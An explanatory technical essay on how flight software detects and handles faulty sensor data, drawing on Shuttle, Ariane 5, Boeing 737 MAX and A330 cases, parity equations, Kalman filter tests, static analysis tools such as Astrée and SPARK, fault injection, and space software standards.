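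A longer persistence time would have helped the SSLV, and probably NEAR, because their disturbances were brief. It would not have helped Hakuto-R, because the crater floor was 3 kilometres lower than the software expected and the disagreement would have outlasted any wait.

Software can also consider how likely a fault was beforehand. Tech Briefs describes a technique that uses conditional probabilities to evaluate a series of fault detections and filter out occasional false alarms. Suppose an accelerometer fails during stage separation on one flight in 10,000, while the shock of separation pushes a healthy one past its limit on one flight in 100. About 99% of the alarms at that moment would be false. The same alarm during a smooth burn would be much more likely to indicate a real fault.

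The flight control computer itself commands stage separations and engine starts, so it can apply a higher limit or a longer persistence time around them. But a violent shock can also break a sensor, and the software would then take longer to detect the damage.

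## How should a flight computer check sensor data, and what should it do when a check fails?

A useful limit lies above the errors of healthy sensors and below the error that would endanger the vehicle. Boykin, Thibodeau and Schneider's *Evolution of Shuttle Avionics Redundancy Management/Fault Tolerance* describes how engineers looked for such limits for the Space Shuttle's three inertial units. To identify which unit had failed, they usually set the limit 20% above the largest normal errors in their simulations. To detect a failure, they used the highest limit that still kept the Shuttle within its safety and mission rules.

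When only two units were left during ascent, an accelerometer error between about 0.005 and 0.0165 g could make them disagree without the software being able to tell which one was wrong. Ground controllers were ready to identify the faulty unit using radar tracking. The designers also wanted no more than one false alarm in 500 missions, so they had to set limits wide enough that some real failures would go undetected. Boykin and colleagues suggested basing the limits on the measured performance of the flight hardware, which was usually much better than its specification.

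### Checks on a single sensor

The simplest checks need only one sensor's readings.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What sets the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity flag | Faults that the sending unit detects in itself | Faults outside its self-tests, such as a bent angle-of-attack vane | The designers' choice of self-tests |
| Range | Impossible values | Wrong values within the range | The vehicle's physical limits, plus sensor error |
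| Rate of change | Sudden jumps | Slow drift, and a wrong value that stays constant after the jump | The fastest real change between readings, plus noise |
| Frozen value | A sensor or data link that repeats one number | Wrong values that still vary | How long a healthy sensor's reading can stay exactly the same |

The Shuttle inertial units' built-in tests covered about 90% of failures. Software tests could identify 60 to 80% of the rest, for a total of 96 to 98%. The software first compared the units, and if two disagreed, it used their built-in tests to choose between them. It did not reject a unit on its built-in test alone, because the test could raise a false alarm.

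A range limit can be wrong even when the quantity is simple. The Shuttle's software originally treated a small steering jet as leaking if its temperature fell below 9°C, because leaking propellant cools the jet as it evaporates. Vacuum tests led engineers to lower the limit to -1°C. On early flights, healthy jets cooled below that during re-entry and the software shut them off, so engineers lowered the limit again. The check could never have worked on the smallest jets, because even a real leak could not cool them enough to reach the limit.

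A rule that requires several failed checks in a row can miss an intermittent fault. In *Fault Detection and Isolation Strategy for Redundant Inertial Measurement Units*, Zanetti, Alaniz and colleagues (2014) instead count failed checks within a moving window. They label a unit "suspect" when the count reaches one threshold and "failed" when it reaches a higher one.

A faulty sensor that exceeds its limit in 90% of samples has a 35% chance of exceeding it ten times in a row, but a 93% chance of exceeding it in at least eight of ten samples. A healthy sensor that randomly exceeds the limit once in 1,000 samples would almost never do so in eight of ten. On the A330, no spike lasted long enough to trigger the one-second rule, but a count of spikes over a longer period would have kept growing.

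### Two stuck gyroscopes can outvote a good one

Comparing readings from two units can expose a wrong value that looks reasonable on its own. The limit on their difference has to be wider than the limit on a single sensor's error, because both units contribute errors. If each unit's random errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second, the difference has a standard deviation of about 0.14 degrees per second.

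The Shuttle had four gyroscopes measuring the rotation rate about each axis. Its original software took the median of three and kept the fourth on standby. A gyroscope stuck at zero was hard to detect because the Shuttle normally turned so slowly that healthy ones also read close to zero.

If a second gyroscope then stuck at zero, the median would always be zero. If the Shuttle began to turn at 3 degrees per second, the readings would be 0, 0 and 3, and the software would reject the 3. It would then bring in the fourth gyroscope, which would also read 3, and reject that too. Simulations showed that the Shuttle would become unstable during ascent and re-entry.

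Engineers changed the software to use all four readings and choose between the middle two, which are 0 and 3 in the example. The first version switched between them depending on how far apart they were, and the resulting jumps could quadruple the propellant used by the steering jets. The next version chose the larger reading and kept using that sensor unless the other became clearly more active.

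### Parity equations

Comparing sensors is easier if the vehicle's motion cancels out and only the errors remain. A combination of readings that does this is called a parity equation. For four units measuring the same rate, Zanetti and colleagues calculate one value for each unit. For unit 1 it is

$$\varepsilon_1 = \frac{3y_1 - y_2 - y_3 - y_4}{\sqrt{12}}$$

where $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the readings. If all four are correct, the result is zero at any rotation rate. Dividing by $\sqrt{12}$ gives $\varepsilon_1$ the same standard deviation as a single sensor's error. In the following example, that standard deviation is 0.1 degrees per second and the limit is 0.4.

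| Unit | Reading (degrees per second) | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | -0.58 |
| 2 | 10.1 | -0.46 |
| 3 | 9.9 | -0.69 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 1.73 |

All four values exceed the limit because unit 4's error enters every equation. The software therefore treats the unit with the largest absolute value as faulty. If the vehicle turned 100 degrees per second faster and every reading rose by 100, the last column would not change.

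Sensor errors grow with the motion being measured. An error of 0.1% of the reading is 0.01 degrees per second when the vehicle rotates at 10 degrees per second, and 0.1 when it rotates at 100. Zanetti and colleagues therefore recalculate the limit as the vehicle moves. They base it on the unit whose reading is closest to the average, so that a faulty unit with an enormous reading cannot widen the limit used to check it.

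The test also runs twice, once on heavily smoothed data to find small, slowly growing errors that would spoil navigation, and once on lightly smoothed data to find sudden errors that would disturb steering. The method assumes that units fail one at a time. With three units left, it can still identify which one fails next, but with two it can only detect that one has failed.

Parity equations also work for sensors that point in different directions. *Fault Detection and Isolation of the Multi-Sensor Inertial System* gives the general form. The readings $M$ are

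$$M = H\Omega + \eta + \varepsilon$$

where $\Omega$ is the true rotation, the matrix $H$ describes where the sensors point, $\eta$ is the fault and $\varepsilon$ is now the noise. Engineers choose a matrix $V$ for which $VH = 0$. Multiplying by it removes the motion:

$$VM = V\eta + V\varepsilon$$

For example, three gyroscopes point along the x, y and z axes, and a fourth points at an equal angle to all of them. The fourth should read the sum of the others divided by $\sqrt{3}$. If it reads 1 degree per second more than that, either it is reading 1 degree per second too high or one of the others is reading 1.73 too low. With only this one equation, the computer can detect a fault but can't identify the faulty sensor.

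Wilcox (1973), in *Competitive Evaluation of Failure Detection Algorithms for Strapdown Redundant Inertial Instruments*, compared algorithms for six sensors set at right angles to the faces of a dodecahedron. Any four of the sensors form a parity equation, which gives 15 equations. A single faulty sensor affects the ten equations that include it, and the five that stay near zero identify it. Like the six accelerometers on the Boeing 777, this arrangement can identify a first and a second failure, which nine sensors in three ordinary sets of three cannot always do.

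According to Strapdown Associates, parity equations are good at finding large failures quickly but poor at finding small errors that build up over time. They also cannot detect an error that affects all the sensors equally, because it cancels out just as real motion does. For example, if four parallel gyroscopes all saturate at 250 degrees per second, every parity value is zero.

### A 2026 test with sixteen small units

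In *Fault Detection and Isolation of MEMS IMU Array Based on WOA-MVMD-GLT*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a parity method on 16 cheap inertial units. They mounted the units on a turntable that rotated at 10 degrees per second about each of three axes, then added an artificial error to one gyroscope. When the error was 0.9 degrees per second, the ordinary parity test had a false alarm rate of 4.98% and missed 26.58% of faults.

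The threshold should give about 1% false alarms if the noise is purely random, so the real noise evidently did not fit that assumption. The improved method splits the signals into frequency bands and keeps the band that best matches the original before running the parity test. This cut false alarms to 0% and missed faults to 1.5%. It also reduced the detection delay for a slowly growing error from 0.04 to 0.03 seconds.

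The improvement is large, but the turntable moved steadily and only one gyroscope was faulty. A parachute opening or stage separation would change the real signals much more abruptly and could disturb all the units at once. The experiment is better evidence about noisy sensors in smooth motion than about the shocks that disrupted sensor readings on Schiaparelli and the SSLV.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

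A vehicle with only one sensor of a kind can compare its readings with a prediction. Navigation software often uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each measurement, compares it with the real one and corrects its estimate according to how uncertain each is. The difference between measurement and prediction is the residual, $r$. A common test for a single quantity is

$$\frac{r^2}{P + R} > 6.63$$

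where $P$ and $R$ are the variances (squared standard deviations) of the prediction and the measurement. If the model is right, random errors exceed this limit 1% of the time. For example, if a lander's predicted altitude is uncertain by 10 metres and its radar by 5, a residual of 40 metres gives 1,600 divided by 125, or 12.8, and the software rejects the reading.

At 50 readings a second, a limit that rejects 1% of good readings would reject one every two seconds on average. Discarding a single good reading does little harm, but the software needs stronger evidence to reject the sensor. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends tracking a moving average of each sensor's test value to expose gradual deterioration. The filter can then give a suspect sensor less weight instead of excluding it. If the error looks like a constant offset, the filter can estimate the offset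 and subtract it. *Fault-Tolerant Spacecraft Attitude Determination using State Estimation Techniques* (2025) applies a stricter rule, testing each sensor separately and using only those that pass.

Li and colleagues point out that Kalman filters can hide slow faults. The filter uses each reading to correct its estimate, so a drifting sensor gradually pulls the estimate with it and the residual stays small.

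The test also depends on the model used to make the prediction. Hakuto-R's software rejected readings from a working rangefinder because it did not allow for a 3-kilometre drop in the ground. Engineers setting the gyroscope limits for the Space Launch System, NASA's Moon rocket, considered its planned trajectory, how it bends and how it responds to abnormal conditions, according to Park, Smith and Oliver in *Sensor Data Quality and Angular Rate Down-Selection Algorithms on SLS EM-1*. A mistake in any of these models could make a limit too tight or too loose.

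### Using a saturation flag

When a gyroscope saturates, the software can use the sensor's limit as a rough estimate of the rotation rate, but it should also record that the estimate is poor.

Suppose a lander's gyroscope saturates and the computed tilt ends up wrong by 165 degrees, as on Schiaparelli. A radar then measures the true tilt, 0 degrees, with an uncertainty of 10 degrees. If the filter still treats its own tilt as accurate to 1 degree, the test gives

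$$\frac{165^2}{1^2 + 10^2} \approx 270$$

and the filter rejects the radar. If it had instead treated the rate as uncertain by 100 degrees per second during one second of saturation, its tilt would be uncertain by about 100 degrees. The test value would then be 2.7, so the filter would accept the radar, and its correction would bring the tilt to within 2 degrees of the truth. (This treats tilt as a single number. Real filters work in three dimensions and handle such large errors less neatly.)

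Raising the uncertainty therefore helps only if another measurement arrives later. The software can also look for a different source of rotation data during the saturation. *Inertial Sensor Arrays, Maximum Likelihood, and Cramér-Rao Bound* (2015) removes saturated gyroscopes from the calculation and uses several accelerometers instead. If two accelerometers lie a distance $d$ apart on a line at right angles to the axis of rotation, and both point along that line, their readings differ by

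$$\Delta a = \omega^2 d$$

where $\omega$ is the rotation rate in radians per second. With a spacing of 10 centimetres, a rate of 200 degrees per second produces a difference of 1.2 metres per second squared. A pull on the whole vehicle affects both accelerometers equally and cancels out. At 10 degrees per second the difference is only 0.003, so the method is much better at high rates, which is when gyroscopes saturate. The rate is squared, so the difference does not reveal the direction of rotation. Software can infer that from the motion just before saturation.

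*Stretch-ICP* describes two other methods that depend more on the situation. One needs the vehicle to be at rest before and after the motion, and the other uses the regular signal from a magnetometer on a small spinning aircraft. Neither would suit a parachute descent on Mars, which has no global magnetic field.

Machine learning can also reconstruct the missing part of the signal. In an example from *MoE-Gyro* (2025), a gyroscope with a limit of 450 degrees per second was turning at 1,731.8, and the model estimated 1,453.7. This removed 78% of the error, but the remaining 278 degrees per second would still put the computed attitude off by about 28 degrees after a tenth of a second. A model may also do worse on motion unlike its training data. A filter should therefore treat such an estimate as uncertain too.

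### From one sensor to two on the Boeing 737 MAX

The first flight control software for the Boeing 737 MAX did not compare readings from the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors. Its MCAS function, which pushed the nose down if the angle became too high in manual flight with the flaps up, relied on a single sensor. False readings activated MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people aboard.

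According to the FAA (2020), each MCAS activation could move the horizontal stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. The pilots could counter this with their electric trim switches, but doing so reset MCAS, which acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

A repair shop had miscalibrated the Lion Air aircraft's angle-of-attack sensor. The aircraft's inertial units pass on the sensor's readings and can detect a broken electrical circuit, but this sensor's circuit worked, so its data carried a valid flag. The FAA calls such data "valid erroneous".

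The new software compares the left and right sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose that limit to allow for the sensors' tolerances and brief differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The software cannot determine which sensor is wrong, but it doesn't have to, because pilots can finish the flight without MCAS.

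For smaller differences, the software takes the median of the two current readings and its own previous result. If the previous result was 4 degrees and the sensors now read 4 and 8, the result stays at 4. The result changes only when both readings are above it or both are below it, so a spike in one sensor has no effect. The A330's software, by contrast, let a spike through at half its size if the spike was present when the 1.2-second hold ended.

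If an inertial unit reports that one angle-of-attack sensor has failed, MCAS keeps using the other, with no second reading to check it against. The FAA accepted this because a second independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable. MCAS can also now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and a separate limit leaves the pilots enough control of the aircraft.

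The probability argument is weaker for miscalibration, which may already be present at take-off. But comparing the two sensors would normally have exposed a badly miscalibrated one on its first flight after the repair, while the other still worked. Limiting what MCAS can do is the stronger protection, because it works even if every check fails to detect bad data.

### A wrong azimuth that both units accepted

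On 25 January 2018, an Ariane 5 on flight VA241 headed about 20 degrees too far south from its first seconds. Arianespace (2018) reports that the rocket and its flight program worked perfectly, but both inertial units had started with the wrong azimuth, the compass direction used to align them. The specification gave 90 degrees, the usual value for launches to geostationary transfer orbit, instead of the 70 degrees this mission needed.

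Ground stations lost telemetry after 9 minutes and 26 seconds because the rocket was off course. It released its two satellites into an orbit tilted 20 degrees to the equator instead of 3, although the orbit's highest and lowest points were close to plan. The satellites had to use their own propulsion to reach their final orbits.

No range check would have caught this error, because 90 degrees is an ordinary azimuth. The units gave matching outputs because both had received the same number. Parity equations would not have helped, because the gyroscopes were measuring the rotation correctly. A check based on past missions could have made things worse by passing 90 degrees and flagging 70.

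To catch the error, the software or an engineer needed the correct azimuth from a separate source. That source could have been the trajectory calculation for this mission before launch, or an independent measurement of position in flight. A rocket heading 20 degrees off course is about 35 kilometres from where it should be after travelling 100 kilometres horizontally.

Engineers test each mission on a simulator before launch, but ESA's *Action plan approved for next Ariane 5 launches* (2018) says that a few parameters, by their nature, cannot be verified there. The inquiry recommended more consistency checks on the launch documents and better end-to-end verification of mission-specific values. Such a check has to use a separately prepared value, because it will pass if the person writing it copies 90 from the faulty specification.

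### What to do when a check fails

The best response depends on how long the vehicle can manage without the data and whether it has another source.

| Response | When it works | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the unit | Another unit of a different design can take over | A shared fault stops every unit |
| Hold the last value | The interruption is short and the value changes slowly | The value becomes outdated |
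| Clamp to a limit | The true value is only slightly beyond the limit | Errors build up if the software adds the value to a running total |
| Switch to another unit | The fault affects only one unit | The new unit has the same fault |
| Degrade to a simpler mode | The vehicle can fly safely without the lost function | The simpler mode may abandon the mission unnecessarily |
| Keep sending flagged data | The receiver can judge when to use it | The receiver ignores or misreads the flag |

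Holding a value is safer for some quantities than others. If a rocket is turning at 2 degrees per second, holding its attitude for half a second causes an error of 1 degree. Holding the rate and using it to keep updating the attitude causes almost no error if the turn is steady.

A source too inaccurate for navigation can still help identify a faulty sensor. If the Shuttle's last two inertial units disagreed about attitude during re-entry, the software could estimate attitude by adding up the readings of the separate gyroscopes used for steering. This estimate drifted by about 70 degrees an hour, far too much for normal navigation. But it drifted little more than a degree in one minute, so it was good enough to identify a unit with a large error.

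NASA requires safety-critical software to respond in time to prevent a hazard and to be able to put the system into a safe state. A rocket during ascent cannot safely switch off its engine and wait for instructions, as an orbiting spacecraft often can, so its software has to keep steering with whatever data remain.

### Should a faulty unit keep sending data?

After the loss of flight 501, the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended in R3 that no sensor be allowed "to stop sending best effort data". Best-effort data is the closest estimate a unit has available, which it keeps sending after it detects a fault. A fail-silent unit instead stops sending data when it detects a fault.

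The Board mainly argued that an error in shared software could stop both inertial units at once, even though they could have continued to supply attitude. In a related recommendation, R6, it advised confining an exception, where possible, to the task in which it occurs. On flight 501, this would have stopped the unneeded alignment task and left the attitude calculation running.

Experience on the Shuttle supports the Board. On the sixth mission, one accelerometer in an inertial unit was noisy for the whole flight. The unit still navigated well, and the Shuttle used it almost exclusively for attitude. Shutting it down would have discarded good gyroscope data because of one bad accelerometer. Zanetti and colleagues nevertheless use either all of a unit's data or none of it. One reason is that high-grade units combine measurements from all three axes when they correct their outputs, so a fault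 in one axis can affect the others.

The case for fail-silent units is that a damaged processor may be unable to judge its own estimate. Silence is also hard to mistake for a measurement, whereas the Ariane computer treated a diagnostic message as flight data. On Qantas flight 72, the faulty unit had detected a problem in its inertial half but kept sending air data marked as valid. If it had gone silent then, the flight control computers would have used the two healthy units, and the aircraft would probably not have pitched down.

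Flight 501 and flight 72 therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a failing inertial unit should keep sending data, because the A330 had two good units left and Ariane 5 had none. An inertial unit usually cannot detect whether it is the last one working, but the flight control computer can. This favours having the unit send best-effort data with a clear flag, which the computer can ignore as long as it has unflagged data from elsewhere. If it has no other data, the computer can use the flagged data with a larger uncertainty.

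For this to work, the flag must cover everything the fault might have affected, which on flight 72 included the air data. Diagnostic messages also need a format that no receiver can confuse with measurements. Even then, R3 is too broad because it applies to every sensor and every fault. A unit with a damaged processor may send nonsense marked as valid or block the data bus for other equipment, so something outside the unit should be able to cut it off.

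Neither rule helps when a unit fails to detect its own fault. The Swedish cargo aircraft's inertial unit marked its false pitch angle as valid, so a fail-silent unit would also have kept sending it.

### When may a rejected sensor return?

Permanent rejection is simple and does little harm if there are enough healthy spares. The A330 and the redesigned 737 MAX both exclude certain data or functions for the rest of the flight. On the SSLV, the same policy removed all six accelerometers after a brief shock. Readmitting sensors too easily is also dangerous. On the Boeing 777 over Australia, the software resumed using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier.

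Zanetti and colleagues' "suspect" status is a compromise, since a suspect unit can return to normal as its earlier failures drop out of the moving window. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* likewise recommends preferring the healthier sensor while continuing to read the others, so that the system can recover. A computer that stops reading a rejected sensor cannot detect whether the sensor is working again.

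The conditions for readmitting a sensor should be stricter than those for rejecting it. For example, software might reject a gyroscope after it differs from the others by more than 1 degree per second for half a second, but readmit it only after it stays within 0.5 degrees per second of them for ten seconds. If both used the same limit, a sensor near that limit could repeatedly drop out and return, causing a jump in the data each time.

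The sensor also has to agree with the others while the vehicle is maneuvering. A gyroscope stuck at zero will match healthy ones as long as the vehicle flies straight, so ten seconds of agreement in straight flight is weak evidence that it works, and a planned turn is a better test.

If a temporary fault leaves an inertial unit's computed attitude wrong by 5 degrees, the attitude will still be wrong by 5 degrees after the gyroscopes return to measuring rates correctly. The flight computer should give the unit a new starting attitude from a trusted source before using its results again.

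If all the sensors fail a check together, the software should treat a faulty check or a shared disturbance as a possible cause before it rejects them all. It can briefly use its last good estimate and then test the sensors again.

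## What can analysis, tests and standards establish before flight?

Flight is often the first time a real fault tests the software's limits, fallbacks and rules for readmitting sensors. Engineers can look for mistakes beforehand by running the software on chosen inputs, but they can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion input combinations. Trying a million per second would take about 585,000 years. The alternative is static analysis, in which a tool examines a program without running it.

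### Following a range through four lines

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the 1970s, is a form of static analysis that tracks sets of values through a program. The simplest description of a set is an interval, which gives the lowest and highest values in the set.

The program below reads a horizontal velocity in metres per second, adds a correction `c` between -2 and 2, multiplies the sum by 400 and converts the result to a 16-bit signed integer. The tool adds two intervals by adding their lower ends together and their upper ends together. To multiply an interval by a positive number, it multiplies both ends by that number. The figures are invented, but the second velocity range is five times the first because Ariane 5's horizontal velocity built up five times faster than Ariane 4's.

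| Program line | If velocity is 0 to 20 | If velocity is 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| `v := read_velocity` | 0 to 20 | 0 to 100 |
| `e := v + c` | -2 to 22 | -2 to 102 |
| `b := 400 * e` | -800 to 8,800 | -800 to 40,800 |
| `out := int16(b)` | Always fits: proved safe | May exceed 32,767: alarm |

The first result is a proof that covers every velocity from 0 to 20, including fractional values that testers would be unlikely to try. In the second case, the tool raises an alarm because an overflow becomes possible at about 79.9 metres per second.

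*Introduction* (Miné, 2012) opens a course on abstract interpretation with the Ada statement that failed on Ariane 5 flight 501. Like the last two lines of the example, the statement scales a value, here the horizontal bias (BH), and converts it.

An analysis tool that used Ariane 4's velocities would have passed the code that failed on Ariane 5. Its proof would have been correct, because the code was safe at those velocities.

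Engineers can make the result less dependent on one trajectory by giving the tool a wider input range, such as everything the accelerometers can measure. In the example, this would produce an alarm whichever rocket carried the unit. They can also work backwards to the highest safe velocity, 79.9 metres per second, and publish it as a limit on the unit's use. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted suppliers to declare limits of this kind.

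### Why a safe program can raise an alarm

An alarm means that the tool could not prove an operation safe. The operation may still be harmless, because the tool may consider values that a variable never takes.

If a program copies a velocity between 0 and 100 into a second variable and later subtracts one from the other, the difference is always zero. A tool that uses interval arithmetic computes a range of -100 to 100, however, because it does not track that the two variables are equal. If the program then multiplies the difference by 400, the computed range grows to -40,000 to 40,000, and the tool raises a false alarm.

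Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, in *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software*, used richer descriptions to avoid such alarms. One, the octagon, records limits on the sums and differences of pairs of variables. For the two velocities, it would record $x - y \le 0$ and $y - x \le 0$, so the difference must be zero.

Loops are harder, because flight software repeats the same loop for the whole flight and carries values from one cycle to the next. A simple smoothing filter might calculate

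$$x_{n+1} = 0.9\,x_n + u_n$$

where $x$ starts at zero and each input $u_n$ lies between -1 and 1. After one cycle $x$ lies between -1 and 1, after two between -1.9 and 1.9, and after three between -2.71 and 2.71. The limits approach 10 without ever reaching it, so a tool that followed the loop cycle by cycle would never finish.

The tool instead uses a technique called widening with thresholds, in which it widens the interval to a limit from a list and checks whether $x$ stays inside after one more cycle. If the list contains 8 and 16, it tries 8 first. One more cycle could take $x$ to $0.9 \times 8 + 1 = 8.2$, so 8 is too small. From 16, one more cycle gives at most 15.4, so $x$ can never leave the range from -16 to 16, however long the program runs. Filters that depend on their last two values need an ellipse instead of an interval, because interval analysis often finds no limit for them.

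If a program computes velocity by adding up accelerations between 0 and 2.5 metres per second squared, the total can keep growing for as long as the loop runs, so an analysis tool can bound it only if someone supplies a maximum time. Over 40 seconds, about as long as Ariane's alignment was set to run after lift-off, the velocity cannot exceed 100 metres per second. Analysing an inertial unit's software therefore requires assumptions about time as well as about the sensors.

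### From Ariane 5 to Airbus

The Ariane 5 programme applied abstract interpretation to its software before the second flight, in October 1997. Lacan and colleagues described the work in 1998. The tool searched the Ada code for overflows, divisions by zero, array errors and uninitialised variables, and it found the flight 501 error automatically.

That was a good demonstration of the tool, but it does not show that the tool would have saved the first rocket. The original team already knew that BH could overflow but trusted its large margin, so they would have learned nothing new from an automatic alarm. The alarm might still have helped, because someone would have had to enter a maximum velocity to silence it, and a reviewer can compare a number with a trajectory more easily than a phrase such as "large margin".

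The best-documented tool of this kind for flight software is Astrée, developed in Paris for C programs. *Field-Sensitive Value Analysis of Embedded C Programs with Union Types*, one of several papers on how it works, explains that Astrée finds every run-time error of the kinds it covers but may also raise false alarms. These kinds include integer and floating-point overflow, division by zero and access beyond the end of an array.

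Engineers can use a static analyser only if it raises few false alarms. If one line in a hundred of a 380,000-line program caused a false alarm, one person spending an hour on each of the 3,800 alarms would need about two years. *The parallel implementation of the Astrée static analyzer* reports that Astrée raised no false alarms on two fly-by-wire programs, which turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces. The analysis took an hour for a program of 70,000 lines and ten and a half hours for a more complex one of 380,000 lines.

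Airbus's primary flight control software grew from 130,000 lines in the first version for the A340 to a million for the A380 (Cousot 2007). *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) reports that Astrée also reached zero false alarms on a family of Airbus control programs of up to a million lines.

The developers eliminated every false alarm on the Airbus programs by adding new descriptions and refining old ones to suit that software. In *Symbolic Methods to Enhance the Precision of Numerical Abstract Domains*, two such refinements removed up to hundreds of alarms from a single program. The zero-alarm result therefore applies to one family of programs, and the tool may at first produce many alarms on a different kind of software. A case study on space software suggested that adapting the tool to a related field takes limited effort.

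The version of Astrée in these papers also excluded programs that use recursion, allocate memory during execution or run several tasks at once. Much flight software runs several tasks at once, and the 2012 paper describes a prototype, Thésée, that extends the method to such programs.

### Safe arithmetic can still give a wrong answer

A proof that a program has no run-time errors covers only the kinds of error it checks for. The A330's angle-of-attack algorithm averaged a spike with a correct reading and got 26 degrees, a number that fits easily in its format. Schiaparelli's software added up a clamped rotation rate without overflow. A tool that checks for run-time errors would probably have found none in either case.

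A clamp can remove a useful alarm. If the example program limits `b` to 32,767 before the conversion, the tool can prove the conversion safe at any velocity, but with no correction, the program stores 100 metres per second as about 82.

Engineers can widen the search by writing assertions, statements of what should be true at a given point in the program. Schiaparelli's software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar range by the cosine of the tilt. If the range is between 0 and 10 kilometres and the tilt can have any value, the altitude can be anywhere from -10 to 10 kilometres, because the cosine varies from -1 to 1. An assertion that altitude is never negative would therefore raise an alarm before any simulation of the parachute descent. Engineers could have silenced the alarm by assuming that the tilt stays below 90 degrees, but they would then have had to ask what guaranteed that.

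### Proving each routine separately with SPARK

SPARK is a subset of Ada with a tool that tries to prove programs correct. AdaCore's *Programming Languages for Space Software* recommends both languages for the most critical space software, though AdaCore sells tools for them. Programmers write a precondition for a routine, and the tool has to prove that the routine works whenever the precondition is true and that the precondition is true at every call.

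In the example, a routine that scales and converts `e` could have the precondition that `e` lies between -81 and 81. The first proof is easy, because 400 times 81 is 32,400. For the second, the calling code has to show that `v + c` is at most 81, which means that `v` must be at most 79. If the velocity comes from another routine, that routine has to guarantee the limit. The chain ends at the sensor, because a proof about the software cannot limit the rocket's speed.

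The programmer can then either assume that the velocity never exceeds 79, which is the Ariane mistake in a more visible form, or test the reading and decide what the software should do if it is higher.

A proof covers every value in the stated range, so unlike the run-time contracts that Garlington criticised, it can reveal a broken precondition without a test that triggers it. Someone who knows the trajectory still has to check the assumption that the proof ultimately rests on.

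Engineers can also use provers to prove that software meets its specification, but this takes much more work. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, engineers wrote 115,000 lines of specification and produced 87,000 lines of Ada from them. Even a complete proof of this kind would not have prevented the A330 from pitching down, because its computers were following their specification.

### What real hardware adds

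An analysis of source code cannot find a fault in the compiler, the processor or a sensor. It also depends on the rules of a particular machine, because converting an out-of-range value in C can give different results on different computers.

A hardware-in-the-loop test is a closed-loop simulation in which the real flight computer runs its finished program. It can include real inertial units, which the Ariane 5 tests left out. The test covers delays, bus messages, flags and the behaviour of two computers that read the same sensor at slightly different moments, as on the A330. Using real hardware can also reveal a wrong assumption that an analysis would repeat, such as the assumed 15-millisecond duration of the saturation flag on Schiaparelli.

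However, each run covers only one flight. Runs of the example program at 10, 15 and 20 metres per second would all pass without testing what happens at 80. The simulated motion also comes from a model, so an error in the model carries over into the test, as it did in Schiaparelli's Monte Carlo simulations.

### Breaking sensors on purpose

Fault injection tests how a system responds to failures by causing them deliberately. Engineers can disconnect a cable, alter messages on the data bus or change a reading inside the software.

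*Avis* (2021) describes a systematic method for simulating sensor failures in drones. The researchers added a small library to ArduPilot and PX4, two widely used open-source autopilots. Each time a driver reads a gyroscope, accelerometer, satellite receiver, compass or barometer, the library can overwrite the reading and start the autopilot's error handling. A scheduler sets which sensor fails and when during a simulated flight, and records each scenario to avoid repeating it.

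Sensor failures are difficult to test exhaustively because they can occur at so many moments. If a drone reads ten sensors 100 times a second for ten minutes, there are 600,000 possible single failures and about 180 billion possible pairs. *Avis* concentrates on the moments when the autopilot changes mode, for example from take-off to level flight. With ten mode changes and ten sensors, that leaves 100 single failures and 4,950 pairs.

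In the two autopilots, the method found ten previously unknown bugs that led to unsafe conditions. It also found all five known bugs that the researchers had put back into the code. It reached unsafe conditions 2.4 times as fast as Bayesian fault injection, an earlier technique that uses probabilities to choose its tests.

The trouble on Schiaparelli, the SSLV and NEAR began with a parachute opening, a stage separation and an engine start respectively, which supports the experiment's choice of moments. But because the library starts the error handling itself, the experiment tests the response to a failure more than the ability to detect one. It would not have reproduced the false pitch angle on the Swedish cargo flight, which the inertial unit sent as valid.

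Engineers can also inject wrong values that look real. *Research on Damage Analysis of Key Parts of UAV Flight Control System* (2023) did this with a drone's inertial unit in level flight. A drifting output and a lost connection each disrupted the mission, although the drone could still land. A constant offset and a brief drift did not affect flight control. Navigation software can estimate a constant offset and subtract it, which may explain why the offset had no effect. These results apply only to level flight, because the same offset could matter more during a violent manoeuvre.

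Engineers could easily have exposed the flaw in the A330's algorithm once they thought of injecting spikes in pairs, though even a thousand runs with one short spike each would have missed it. Suppose each spike lasts 0.4 seconds, and engineers vary the delay between the starts of the two spikes from 0.04 to 5 seconds in steps of 0.04 seconds, the computers' sampling interval. In about ten of the 125 runs, the second spike is present when the 1.2-second hold ends, and the computer accepts a false angle.

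### Requirements and advice in the standards

The standards a project follows partly determine how much of this work it does. They combine binding requirements, which normally contain the word "shall", with notes, annexes and handbooks that only give advice.

European space projects use the standards of the European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which revised both of its main software standards on 30 April 2025. ECSS-E-ST-40C Rev.1 covers software engineering (ECSS, 2025), and ECSS-Q-ST-80C Rev.2 covers quality and safety assurance (ECSS, 2025). A customer can tailor the engineering standard to a project, so a requirement binds the supplier only if the contract includes it.

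NASA's equivalent is NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022), which is in force until March 2027. NASA's software handbook prints each requirement with advice on meeting it. NASA's *SWE-134* covers safety-critical and mission-critical software, and *SWE-027*, from the previous edition's handbook, covers reused software.

| Subject | Requirement | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-range inputs | ECSS: unit tests include them. NASA: software checks the integrity of inputs and outputs | ECSS: verify inputs in critical software. NASA: reject inputs outside the specified range |
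| Overflow | ECSS: code cannot cause run-time errors | ECSS: check for protection against overflow and for harmful implicit conversions |
| Reused software | ECSS: assess it against the new project's requirements and record the assumptions. NASA: identify its requirements, then verify and validate it | ECSS: record detailed test reports and coverage results with the analysis |
| Error handling | ECSS: control the effects of any remaining run-time errors. NASA: provide error handling | NASA: handle every exception explicitly |

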